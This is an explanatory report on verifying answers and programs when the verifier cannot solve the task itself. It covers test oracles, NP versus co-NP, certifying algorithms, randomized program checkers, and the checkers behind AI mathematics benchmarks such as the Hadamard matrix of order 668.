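# Checking Answers by Running Code When the Verifier Cannot Solve the Task

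## What a test oracle is and why it may require a solution

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging from the results whether the program works. A test consists of an input, the program under test, the program's output, and a means of deciding whether that output is correct. Testers call this last part the test oracle. It can be a stored number, a formula, a second program or a person reading the screen. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle.

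The verifier is the person or AI model that must decide whether an answer is correct. The candidate program is the program being checked, and the specification is the statement, in words or in formal language, of what that program must do.

Mughal and Bilal (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that the oracle is the difficult part of the four; the other three are usually easy to set up. Their example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. To know that 1900 is not one, a tester needs the calendar rule and three divisions. Many tasks are harder because a tester can know the rule and still be unable to work out the answer.

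### Easy inputs, hard answers

For example, a candidate program is given the weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. It must print the smallest possible difference between the two sums when the weights are split into two groups. The correct answer is 0, because 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 both equal 15.

A natural first attempt is the greedy method, which takes the weights from largest to smallest and adds each one to whichever group is lighter so far. The 8 goes in one group and the 7 in the other. The 6 joins the 7 and the 5 joins the 8, so both groups total 13. Adding the 4 to either group makes the totals 17 and 13, so the program prints the difference, 4. It runs quickly without crashing, and 4 looks like a reasonable answer.

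Test inputs for this task are easy to produce. A script of a few lines can generate thousands of random weight lists of varied lengths and weights in a second. Each list also needs an expected output, the number that the test's author takes to be correct for that input. Here that number is the smallest difference over all possible splits, which is what the candidate program is supposed to find. A verifier who could supply this number for every list would already have a correct solution.

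For *n* weights there are 2^(*n*−1) different splits, since each weight can go to either side and swapping the two groups changes nothing. Five weights give 16 splits, few enough to check by hand, but forty give about 550 billion. There are faster exact methods. One builds a table of all the sums that some group can reach, and it works well when the weights are small whole numbers. But its running time grows with the size of the weights, and the general task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input. The table method also helps only a verifier who knows it, and a verifier who believes the greedy method is right will write 4 as the expected output.

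Testing research has also focused more on generating inputs than on checking outputs. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the literature from 1978 to 2012 and noted that researchers had worked on generating test inputs for nearly four decades and had made many significant advances. None of those advances addressed whether the resulting outputs were right.

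### From Howden's oracle to Weyuker's non-testable programs

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 survey, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking whether test output is correct, which might take the form of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or informal descriptions of the design and requirements. All of these except the informal descriptions contain answers worked out before anyone judges the test.

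Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in principle but takes an impractical amount of effort to obtain. She gave several reasons why this happens. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows yet. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. Sometimes the tester has misunderstood what the program should do, and so confidently misjudges its output. A weight-splitter for forty large weights is an example of the first problem. A verifier who trusts the greedy method has something close to the last, which is arguably worse because the verifier doesn't notice that an oracle is missing.

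Even for programs she called "non-testable," Weyuker observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Michael Bolton, a software tester, gives the example of a cosine on his blog DevelopSense. All cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. Likewise, a difference of 40 is impossible for weights that add up to 30. Such partial knowledge is useful, but it does not reveal that the greedy program's 4 is wrong.

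Bolton objects to Howden's definition on broader grounds, arguing that output is correct only relative to some model or principle and that oracles are themselves fallible. A checking program can have bugs, a reference document can be out of date, and an expert can forget something. He therefore prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem on encountering it. This definition suits a tester looking for bugs, but it works less well for a verifier that must accept or reject an answer, because failing to recognise a problem then means accepting the answer.

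### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications into four classes. The largest, with 317, concerns specified oracles, which judge a program's behaviour against a formal specification. For the running example such a specification fits on one line. If each weight *w*ᵢ receives a sign *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1 according to its group, the correct output is

min |*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*w*ₙ|, over all choices of signs.

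This specification is precise and complete, but it does not give the verifier any expected outputs. To confirm that 4 is wrong for the five weights, the verifier has to find a choice of signs that does better. To confirm that a positive number such as 0.3 or 17 is right for some other list, it has to rule out every choice that would do better. Barr and colleagues write that a formal condition on the output can serve as an oracle only if someone can evaluate it in finite time. They also report a remark by Marie-Claude Gaudel, who worked on the theory of testing from formal specifications, that having a formal specification does not guarantee a working test driver. Even finite time is a generous limit, since it allows for going through 550 billion splits.

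Derived oracles (245 publications) take their information from documentation, records of past runs, an earlier version of the program, or a second program for the same task, rather than from a formal specification. Regression testing, the most familiar case, assumes that the previous version was right about everything it already did. If last year's weight-splitter was greedy, the stored answer for 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 is incorrectly 4. Tools that infer rules from a program's behaviour have the same weakness. Daikon, a well-known one, runs a program on a collection of inputs and keeps the candidate rules that no run violated, so the rules describe what the program did on those inputs, including any faults.

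An implicit oracle (76 publications) needs no knowledge of the task. A crash, a deadlock or a memory leak is a fault in nearly any program, so testers can find faults by running software on random data. An implicit oracle can't detect the greedy program's failure, because that program returns a wrong number without crashing.

The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automated oracle is available and a person has to judge. Much of this work tries to reduce that person's effort by using fewer and shorter tests or inputs that a human reader can understand, but it does not make their judgments reliable. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Staats and others in which people classified rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs as correct or incorrect. The participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

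The largest share of the research concerned testers who have a formal specification, but according to the survey, most testers in industry do not have one.

### What one would point to

Since that survey, large language models have begun to write oracles and sometimes act as oracles. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies of these oracles, 81% of them from 2025 or later. In 65 of the studies, the model writes something that another mechanism checks, usually an assertion (a condition that the program's behaviour must satisfy). In 16, the model is the judge, and in the other two it validates an oracle from elsewhere.

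Mughal and Bilal object that earlier classifications sort oracles by form or technique. Two assertions can be identical even if an author took one from a written requirement and a model guessed the other. Mughal and Bilal therefore ask what someone would cite to defend the verdict, and distinguish seven answers.

| Source of authority | What one would point to | Studies with this as main source |
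|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | a written description of the intended behaviour | 35 |
| Implementation-derived | the present code, or the tests that already exist for it | 17 |
| Model-parametric | what the model learned in training | 17 |
| Human-elicited | criteria that a person supplied for this judgement | 7 |
| Reference-differential | a separate program for the same task | 5 |
| Regression from a prior version | what an earlier version did | 2 |
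| Implicit-intrinsic | a crash or a malformed output | 0 |

Six of the seven correspond to classes in the older survey. The new one, the model's own knowledge, is also the least grounded, and an oracle based on it can be wrong with no sign of the error.

In 42 of the 83 studies, just over half, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. This makes these oracles usable on ordinary code, which rarely comes with a written specification, but it also makes a disputed verdict harder to defend. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their screening may have missed about four eligible studies, and if all four used a specification, the share without one would fall to just under half. They also excluded preprints, although much of the work in this field appears first, or only, in that form. It seems safe to say that a large share of these oracles work without a specification, but less safe to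 say that most do.

They rank the sources by how well one could defend a verdict based on each, not by how often the verdict is right, and they acknowledge that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second program.

The running example suggests a further gap. Suppose a model reads the task statement for the weights and writes down 4 as the expected output. Mughal and Bilal's rules would classify this oracle as specification-derived because its authority is the written statement, even though the correct output under that statement is 0. Getting a particular number from the phrase "as small as possible" requires a correct computation. For tasks like this one, it is therefore necessary to ask who worked out the number and how, as well as where the oracle's authority comes from.

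### Two ways to be wrong

An oracle can make two kinds of error, which Cem Kaner calls the miss and the false alarm in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. In a miss, the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong, and in a false alarm, the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. This report uses the term false acceptance when a wrong program or answer passes the check, and false rejection when a correct one fails it.

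Barr and colleagues state the same distinction formally. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and let *D* be the oracle the tester has. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*)), so a false acceptance breaks soundness. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*)), so a false rejection breaks completeness. In general, no real oracle has both properties. *D* may also be undefined for some runs, meaning it gives no verdict.

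The definitions also extend to oracles that return a probability. Such an oracle must do better than a fair coin by a non-negligible margin, because repeated sampling can then raise the tester's confidence as high as desired. Repetition helps only if the oracle is more likely to be right than wrong on the case being tested. If it accepts the greedy program's incorrect answer of 4 nine times out of ten, more samples will make the tester more confident in that answer.

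With the five weights, one wrong expected output can cause both a false acceptance and a false rejection on the same test. If the verifier stores 4 as the expected output, the greedy program passes and a correct program, which prints 0, fails.

Correct expected outputs do not rule out a false acceptance either. For the weights 3, 2 and 1, the best difference is 0, and the greedy method finds it by putting 3 on one side and 2 and 1 on the other. A verifier who tests only on lists like this one will judge every output correctly and still wrongly accept the greedy program.

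The third route is through the specification. Suppose the list holds a single weight, 5. The answer is 5 if one of the two groups may be empty, but the list is not a valid input if both must contain something. The task as worded above does not specify which rule applies. A verifier who assumes the second rule and expects an error message will reject a correct program written by someone who assumed the first.

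Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 report weak or missing assertions, while only 11 report assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. They caution that how often researchers report a failure may differ from how often it happens. The way researchers evaluate oracles gives some reason for this doubt, since 52 of the studies compared the new oracle with a known one, but only 13 tested whether it would catch faults planted in a program.

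A common hope is that a verifier who cannot solve a task can still judge solutions to it by running code. A computer can compare a million outputs with a million expected outputs without error, but the verifier has to supply the expected outputs, choose the inputs and interpret the specification. Does running the code overcome the verifier's inability to solve the task, or does that inability still affect these three steps?

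## Deciding what can be checked without solving the task

How much a verifier can learn from running code depends on the claim it is checking. It can confirm that a given split of the weights balances by adding up each side, but it may be very hard to establish that a program always finds the best split. The first step in checking an answer is therefore to write down its claim and decide which of four kinds it is.

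### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example with the weights | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object with stated properties exists | Some split of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 has difference 0 | The split | In general, nothing short is known |
| No better object exists | No split of 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 has a difference below 2 | In general, nothing short is known | A better split |
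| A program is right on every input | The greedy program always prints the smallest difference | A proof about that program | One input with a wrong output |
| A loosely specified goal is met | Two porters get fair loads | Nothing, until someone defines "fair" | Nothing, until someone defines "fair" |

One answer can involve several of these claims. The number a weight-splitter prints amounts to two: that some split has this difference, and that no split has a smaller one. The second is trivially true if the number is 0, but otherwise it may need a proof. For the weights 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, the greedy method again gets a difference of 4 (18 against 14), while the split 9 + 8 against 6 + 5 + 4 gets 2. To show that 2 is the minimum, one has to rule out 0 and 1. The total is 32, so the difference is always even and can't be 1. A difference of 0 would need 16 on each side, so the group with the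 9 would need another 7 from the weights 8, 6, 5 and 4. That is impossible, because none of them is 7 and any two of them add up to at least 9.

That proof is short, but it depends on features of this list. Other lists allow different shortcuts. If the weights are whole numbers with an odd total, for instance, the two sides of any split must differ by at least 1. For forty large weights, nobody knows a method that always yields a short proof.

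The verifier should also ask for the split, not just the difference. It can then catch a reported difference that is too small by adding up the two groups, so the only possible error left is that the program missed a better split. More generally, an object that someone can produce and test is easy to check even if nobody knew beforehand whether it existed, so checkers are possible for some unsolved mathematical problems.

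Claims about every input are harder to check. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on programs that justify their own outputs, cites Turing's result that no algorithm can decide in general even whether a program will halt. People do prove particular programs correct, but it can take a lot of work. The article describes a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof took 10,000 lines of script and more than a person-year. One input is enough to refute a claim about every input, if the verifier can tell that the output is wrong. For the greedy program, the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and its balanced split are enough.

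When a goal is loosely specified, the verifier has to work out what it means before computing anything. Cat's Eye Technologies' *Some Notes on Proving Programs* treats "correct" as shorthand for a bundle of properties, many of which people assume without discussing. Suppose two porters are to carry the weights and the task asks for fair loads. Giving 8 and 7 to one and 6, 5 and 4 to the other equalises the weight, but one porter has two parcels and the other has three. Running code can't decide whether that is fair. The verifier has to ask whoever set the task, or choose some properties and report that the check covers only those.

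### Why only one side of a claim is easy to check

People often say that checking is easier than solving. Complexity theory makes this idea precise by sorting yes-or-no questions by how much work they need. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. Going through 2^(*n*−1) splits takes far more steps than that as *n* grows.

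A question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a witness, an object that proves the answer and that a program can check quickly. The definition in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* requires the witness to have polynomial length and the check to take polynomial time. In one of its examples, the question is whether a graph (points, called vertices, some of them joined by edges) contains *k* vertices that are all joined to each other. The witness is those *k* vertices. The question "Does this list have a split with a difference below 2?" is also in NP, and its witness is the split.

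This definition doesn't require a witness for a "no". The class co-NP reverses this, requiring a witness for every "no" but not for a "yes". Rephrasing the question as "Do all splits have a difference of at least 2?" moves it from NP to co-NP, but the only witness is still a split with a smaller difference. So checking is easy when the answer is that such a split exists, but there may be no easy check when the answer is that none does.

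Deciding whether a list of whole-number weights can be split into two groups of equal total weight is NP-complete. So is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every question in NP. If every "no" answer to an NP-complete question had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most researchers consider that very unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

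A problem that looks hard may still have a fast algorithm. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser, who worked hard to show that no polynomial-time algorithm recognises composite numbers before others found one. He argued that an NP-complete problem is a safer choice, because if any problem in NP lacks a fast algorithm, the NP-complete ones do.

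SAT solvers, the programs that decide satisfiability, show the imbalance in practice. When a solver answers "satisfiable", it prints an assignment, which anyone can check by putting the values into the formula. When the answer is "unsatisfiable", many solvers print a proof that a simple program can check one inference at a time. Each inference is easy to check, but there may be very many. Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, report proofs of hundreds of gigabytes and even terabytes. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) considers a verifier that must run in time polynomial in the length of the formula, however long the proof is. Unless NP equals co-NP, such a verifier cannot always fetch the whole proof.

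These statements are about the worst case. A particular "no" can still have a short proof, as the list 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 shows, and for some optimisation problems a short proof of optimality always exists.

### Programs that supply their own witnesses

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, so that the user can check the answer without trusting the program. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dating service trying to arrange as many dates as possible. The clients are the vertices of a graph, and an edge joins two clients who might suit each other. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoint, so nobody has two dates at once. The program returns a matching with five edges, along with a claim of the second kind, that no larger matching exists.

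As its witness, the program also gives every vertex a whole-number label. The checker first tests that no two of the five edges share an endpoint. It then tests that every edge of the graph either touches a vertex labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label of 2 or more. If both tests succeed, the labels limit the size of every possible matching:

- Each vertex labelled 1 can belong to at most one edge of a matching, so these vertices account for at most *n*₁ edges, where *n*₁ is their number.
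- Each edge between two vertices with the same higher label *i* uses up two of them, so they account for at most *n*ᵢ/2 edges, rounded down.

In the example these limits are four and one, so no matching can have more than five edges. The program's matching has five and is therefore optimal. A harder theorem guarantees that suitable labels exist for every graph, but the verifier can check the answer without it.

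Alkassar and colleagues trace the modern use of the idea to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. Two years later a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. The developers needed some days to find the bug. The program already gave a drawing whenever it answered "planar", and they extended it to also give a witness whenever it answered "non-planar". This witness is a part of the graph that has one of two forms that are impossible to draw without crossing edges.

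Even a short checker can have a bug. A published version of the matching checker did not test that the edges share no endpoints, so it could have accepted five edges that put the same client on two dates. Alkassar and colleagues used proof software to verify a complete version, which was feasible because the checker is much simpler than the matching algorithm. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that a witness depends only on the specification, so one verified checker works for every program that supplies witnesses in the same form.

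Alkassar and colleagues, who know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, argue that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. In theory, one can make any algorithm certifying in a weak sense without a serious loss of speed, but the construction needs a formal proof that the algorithm is correct, which a verifier usually lacks. The limit described above still applies to the weights, since a short, quickly checkable witness of optimality for every list would make NP equal to co-NP.

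### Checking a program by calling it

Most programs return an answer without a witness. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a theory of how to check such programs. In general, a checker is a program that tests an answer directly against the specification without computing the answer itself. Blum and Kannan's checkers may also run the candidate program on other inputs and use its outputs, without relying on those outputs being correct.

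Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Manuel Blum's original definition. The checker receives a candidate program *P*, an input *x* and a number *k* that sets the confidence level. It must satisfy two conditions for every program *P* that always halts, and for every *x* and *k*:

- If *P* is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
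- If *P*'s output on *x* is wrong, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

A program can also be right on *x* and wrong on some other input. Fortnow (2004) notes in *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* that the checker may then give either verdict. "Correct" therefore applies only to the output on *x*, and "buggy" means that the program has a fault somewhere, though its output on *x* may still be right.

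The definition so far allows a useless checker that solves the task itself and compares the results. Kompella and Adleman therefore require the checker to take much less time than solving the task, not counting the time spent running *P*. If nobody knows how fast the task can be solved, the checker's time is compared with that of the best known method. *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* explains that this limit forces the checker to differ from any program for the task. Without it, a verifier who believes in the greedy method could write a "checker" that runs the greedy method again and confirms the 4.

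#### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Suppose a program has multiplied two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* and returned *C*. Multiplying them again by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that takes about 3*n*². The checker picks a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, computes *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and compares the result with *Cr*. Each of the three products of a matrix and a column takes about *n*² multiplications. If *C* is right, the two columns always agree.

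In a small example, *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns *C*, which has 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), while *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test finds the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the test misses it. Of the four possible choices of *r*, the two whose second entry is 1 expose the error.

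Each round misses an error with probability at most one half. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has some non-zero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *d* times *r*ⱼ plus a sum that doesn't involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ makes the total zero, so at least half of all choices of *r* reveal the error. If each round uses a new random *r*, the probability that *k* rounds all miss the error is at most 1/2^*k*. For *n* = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes with probability less than one in a million. The bound holds for every wrong *C*, however the program produced it, as long as the arithmetic is exact and the checker draws *r* after *C* is fixed.

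The savings are less certain for other checkers. Kompella and Adleman's checker tests a program that computes *a*^*b* mod *m*, the operation behind RSA encryption. The number of multiplications it needs grows with log log *b*, compared with log *b* for computing the answer, but it repeats its tests many times. For an exponent of 2,048 bits and *k* = 20, a rough count from their procedure gives more than 10,000 multiplications, while repeated squaring finds the answer in about 4,000 at most. Such a checker does less work than solving only when the input is large enough, so a verifier should count the steps for the sizes at hand.

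#### Two graphs that are supposed to differ

Two graphs *G* and *H* are isomorphic if relabeling the vertices of *G* can make its edges exactly those of *H*. Suppose a candidate program decides whether two graphs are isomorphic and returns only "yes" or "no".

After a "yes", the checker uses the program to build a witness, following the steps in the encyclopedia article *Graph isomorphism problem*. It marks one vertex in each graph with a small, distinctive change and calls the program on the modified graphs. On a "no", it moves the mark in *H* to another vertex. On a "yes", it keeps the pair and goes on to the next vertex of *G*. For graphs with ten vertices, this takes at most 55 calls. The checker then relabels *G* using the pairs and compares its edges with those of *H*. If the edges don't match, or if the checker can't find a partner for some vertex of *G*, the program has a bug.

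After a "no" there is nothing to build, so the checker uses random relabelling:

1. It flips a coin to choose *G* or *H*, and keeps the result hidden from the program.
2. It relabels the vertices of the chosen graph at random and calls the result *K*.
3. It calls the program on *G* and *K*.
4. It outputs "buggy" unless the reply is "yes" when *K* came from *G* and "no" when *K* came from *H*.

If *G* and *H* are not isomorphic, a correct program gives the right reply every time. If they are isomorphic, so that the original "no" was wrong, a random relabelling of *G* has the same distribution as a random relabelling of *H*. *K* therefore carries no information about the coin flip, and any program, even one built to deceive, guesses it correctly with probability 1/2. Such a program passes *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*.

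For example, let *G* be a pentagon with its corners numbered 1 to 5 in order, and *H* the five-pointed star drawn through the same corners. Both are a single loop through five vertices, so they are isomorphic, but a faulty program that compares only the lists of edges returns "no". There are 12 different loops through five numbered vertices, and *K* is equally likely to be any of them, so the program returns "yes" with probability 1/12 and "no" with probability 11/12, whichever graph the coin selected. Its chance of giving the expected reply is the average of the two, which is one half.

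The checker only shuffles labels, compares edges and calls the program, all of which takes polynomial time. The fastest known algorithm for graph isomorphism takes somewhat longer than polynomial time in the worst case. No known kind of short written proof works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, but the checker can still test the program's answer that two graphs are not isomorphic by making random choices and calling the program.

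### Which problems have checkers

Fortnow lists several other checkable problems. One is the permanent, which is computed like a determinant but without the minus signs. The list also includes all the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and in EXP, the class it can solve in exponential time. According to Hirahara (2015), in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, every checkable problem lies in both NEXP and coNEXP, the counterparts of NP and co-NP that allow witnesses of exponential length.

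NP-complete problems are no harder than the hardest problems in PSPACE, but nobody knows whether they have checkers. A harder problem can be easier to check, because a program that solves it can answer more of the checker's questions. When a SAT solver answers "satisfiable", the checker can simply fix one variable at a time, call the solver on what remains, and test the resulting assignment. For "unsatisfiable", according to Fortnow, the known interactive methods all seem to need something that can count solutions, and a SAT solver only reports whether any exist.

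The graph isomorphism checker does not settle the question for NP-complete problems, because graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete. Köbler, Schöning and Torán recall in *Graph Isomorphism Is Low for PP* that if it were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, and most researchers expect them to be distinct.

Blum and Kannan asked whether SAT has a checker. Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, wrote that the question had been open for twenty years and that researchers had no widely held belief either way. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) still called it a long-standing open question, and it appears to be open today. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows that NP-complete problems are checkable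 in a broader sense than Blum's if there is a special type of proof for which false proofs can exist but are too hard to find.

Mahmoody and Xiao cite a theorem by Richard Beigel which implies that if two problems can each be solved with the help of a program for the other, then either both have checkers or neither does. Deciding whether a list of weights splits evenly and deciding SAT are two such problems. No general checker is known for SAT, so none is known for a program's claim that no even split exists. The verifier can still look for an argument that fits the particular list, or use an exact method when the weights are small or few.

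## Writing a program that checks the answer itself

When an answer is an object and the specification lists the properties it must have, the verifier can write a program that tests each property. In August 2026, a check of this kind confirmed the answer to a long-standing open question in mathematics.

### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix of order *n* is a table of *n* rows and *n* columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows are orthogonal. Two rows are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives 0. The following matrix has order 4, with plus and minus signs for 1 and −1:

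```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

The second and third rows give the products 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0. The other five pairs of rows also give 0.

Mathematicians write the condition as *HH*ᵀ = *nI*, where *H*ᵀ is *H* with its rows and columns swapped, and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry of *HH*ᵀ in row *i* and column *j* is the sum you get by multiplying rows *i* and *j* of *H* entry by entry and adding the products, so the equation requires this sum to be 0 for every two different rows. The diagonal entries always equal *n*, because multiplying a row by itself gives *n* ones.

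Mathematicians conjecture that such a matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 668 had been the smallest undecided order for roughly the last twenty years. Trying every candidate is hopeless, since a matrix of order 668 has 446,224 entries and therefore 2^446,224 possible fillings. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced matrices for order 668 and for the other eleven orders below 2,000 for which none was known. He had found them with two collaborators and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted the matrix of order 668 on X as a block of plus and minus signs.

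A laptop can check the matrix in at most a few seconds. A matrix of order 668 has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows, and each pair takes 668 multiplications, for a total of about 149 million. The check would catch even a single wrong sign, because that would change the row's dot product with each of the other 667 rows from 0 to 2 or −2. In *New Hadamard matrices*, the mathematician Nechita (2026) describes doing the check on his phone while standing in a queue. He saved the post as a text file and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, for 20 lines of Python that test the entries and the equation.

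Those 20 lines must test both conditions. If they tested only the equation, a trivial matrix with √668 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere would pass. Similarly, if a checker for the weights compares the sums of the two groups but doesn't test that every weight is in one of them, two empty groups pass with a difference of 0. A verifier who lets an AI model write the checker should therefore read the code and compare it with the specification, which is easy for a program this short.

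Nechita accepts one complaint about the announcement, that a large grid of signs gives other mathematicians no ideas to build on. Egan and colleagues, who work on such matrices themselves, have since verified and analysed the claimed ones, and they list 95 orders up to 10,000 for which no matrix is known. The general conjecture remains open. If no matrix of order 668 had existed, a similar script could not have shown that.

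The check also doesn't show who deserves the credit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had included order 668 in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI systems. On 12 August it provisionally marked the problem as "solved by AI". On 16 September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It moved several problems to this label, but its change log doesn't name them, so the last status announced there for order 668 by name is still the provisional "solved by AI". To assign these labels, Epoch relies heavily on what the people involved say about their work.

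### Building checkers for unsolved problems

Each of Epoch AI's open problems comes with a program that checks solutions, which Epoch calls a verifier. Some verifiers only test whether certain whole numbers solve an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians judges whether they are notable enough. Even in the lowest of the four tiers, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch accepts a problem only if a program can check a solution.

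Nobody has a solution to test the checker on, so Epoch tests it on variants of the problem that mathematicians have already solved. For Hadamard matrices, order 428 would be a natural choice, since mathematicians found a matrix of that order in 2005. If the checker rejects that matrix, it has a bug. The verifier can also change the sign of one entry and confirm that the checker rejects the altered matrix. Epoch also reviews the code, partly with AI models.

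Some problems require a construction that works for every positive integer, and no checker can try them all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the collection, describes a workaround in which the AI system must supply an algorithm that the checker runs on selected integers. Nobody knows a construction for any of these integers, so the algorithm can't rely on one copied from the literature. The integers are also so large that searching for a construction would take too long.

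Suppose someone claims to have an algorithm that builds a Hadamard matrix for any order divisible by 4. A checker could ask for matrices of some of the 95 missing orders and test each one as before. An algorithm that only repeats published constructions would fail. One that succeeds every time very probably contains a general method, although it might still fail at an order nobody tried.

Epoch deliberately allows this kind of evidence because it greatly widens the choice of problems. Factoring is another example. A program can check the factors by multiplying them, and specialists believe that factoring certain integers above a certain size within a certain time would require a general breakthrough. A system that does this has almost certainly found something new, but passing the check doesn't prove that its method always works. When an AI system's solution passes the checker, Epoch records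 this on the problem's page but waits for a mathematician's confirmation before updating its headline chart.

### How these checkers fail

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with many singularities (points where the surface is not smooth). Epoch had already changed its prompt in June because the checker could not yet handle one of the methods the prompt described. The other problem asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning one can undo it by letting the string pass through itself once.

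For these problems, the checker could reject a correct answer, and this is hard to discover in advance because nobody has a correct answer to submit. Testing the checker on solved variants helps only if the unknown solution resembles the known ones. The knot problem was presumably harder still to check, because an algorithm that answers "yes" or "no" may not produce anything else to check. The checker therefore needs knots for which someone already knows the answer.

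In September Epoch removed a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, a family of numbers from algebra. A solution would have been a counterexample, and Epoch was no longer confident enough that there is one small enough for its checker. So a witness may be too large to test in practice, even if it is easy to test in principle.

Other problems in the collection may have no solution of the required form. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that the share of such problems is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. It left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept those where opinion is divided. An AI system's failure on a problem in the collection is therefore weak evidence about its ability, while a confirmed success is strong evidence.

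A checker can also accept an answer it should reject. In its launch post, Epoch AI warned that a solution might pass without the conceptual advance that the problem's author wanted to detect. The cause could be a simple bug or, in harder cases, the author might have underestimated how difficult it is to recognise a real solution. Writing a checker for an unsolved problem doesn't require the solution, but it does require knowing the subject well enough to anticipate the forms an answer could take. Epoch's main cost is paying mathematicians to do this work.

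### What a pass establishes

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems with public checkers. The problems take three forms, and what passing the check means depends on the form.

| Form of the problem | Example | What the checker tests | What a pass establishes |
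|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact formula for a number | An integral with the value 1.77425… | Agreement with a numerical value, usually to 20 digits | Strong evidence that the formula is right |
| Beat a published record | Seven rows of whole numbers with all differences distinct and no entry above 111 | All the differences and the largest entry | The new object beats the record |
| Find an object that nobody has found | Three 10 × 10 Latin squares, any two of them orthogonal | Every condition on the squares | The object exists |

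The Latin squares are the same kind of problem as the Hadamard matrix. Each square contains ten symbols, and each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. A short program can test all of these conditions, and squares that pass are a correct answer unless the program has a bug.

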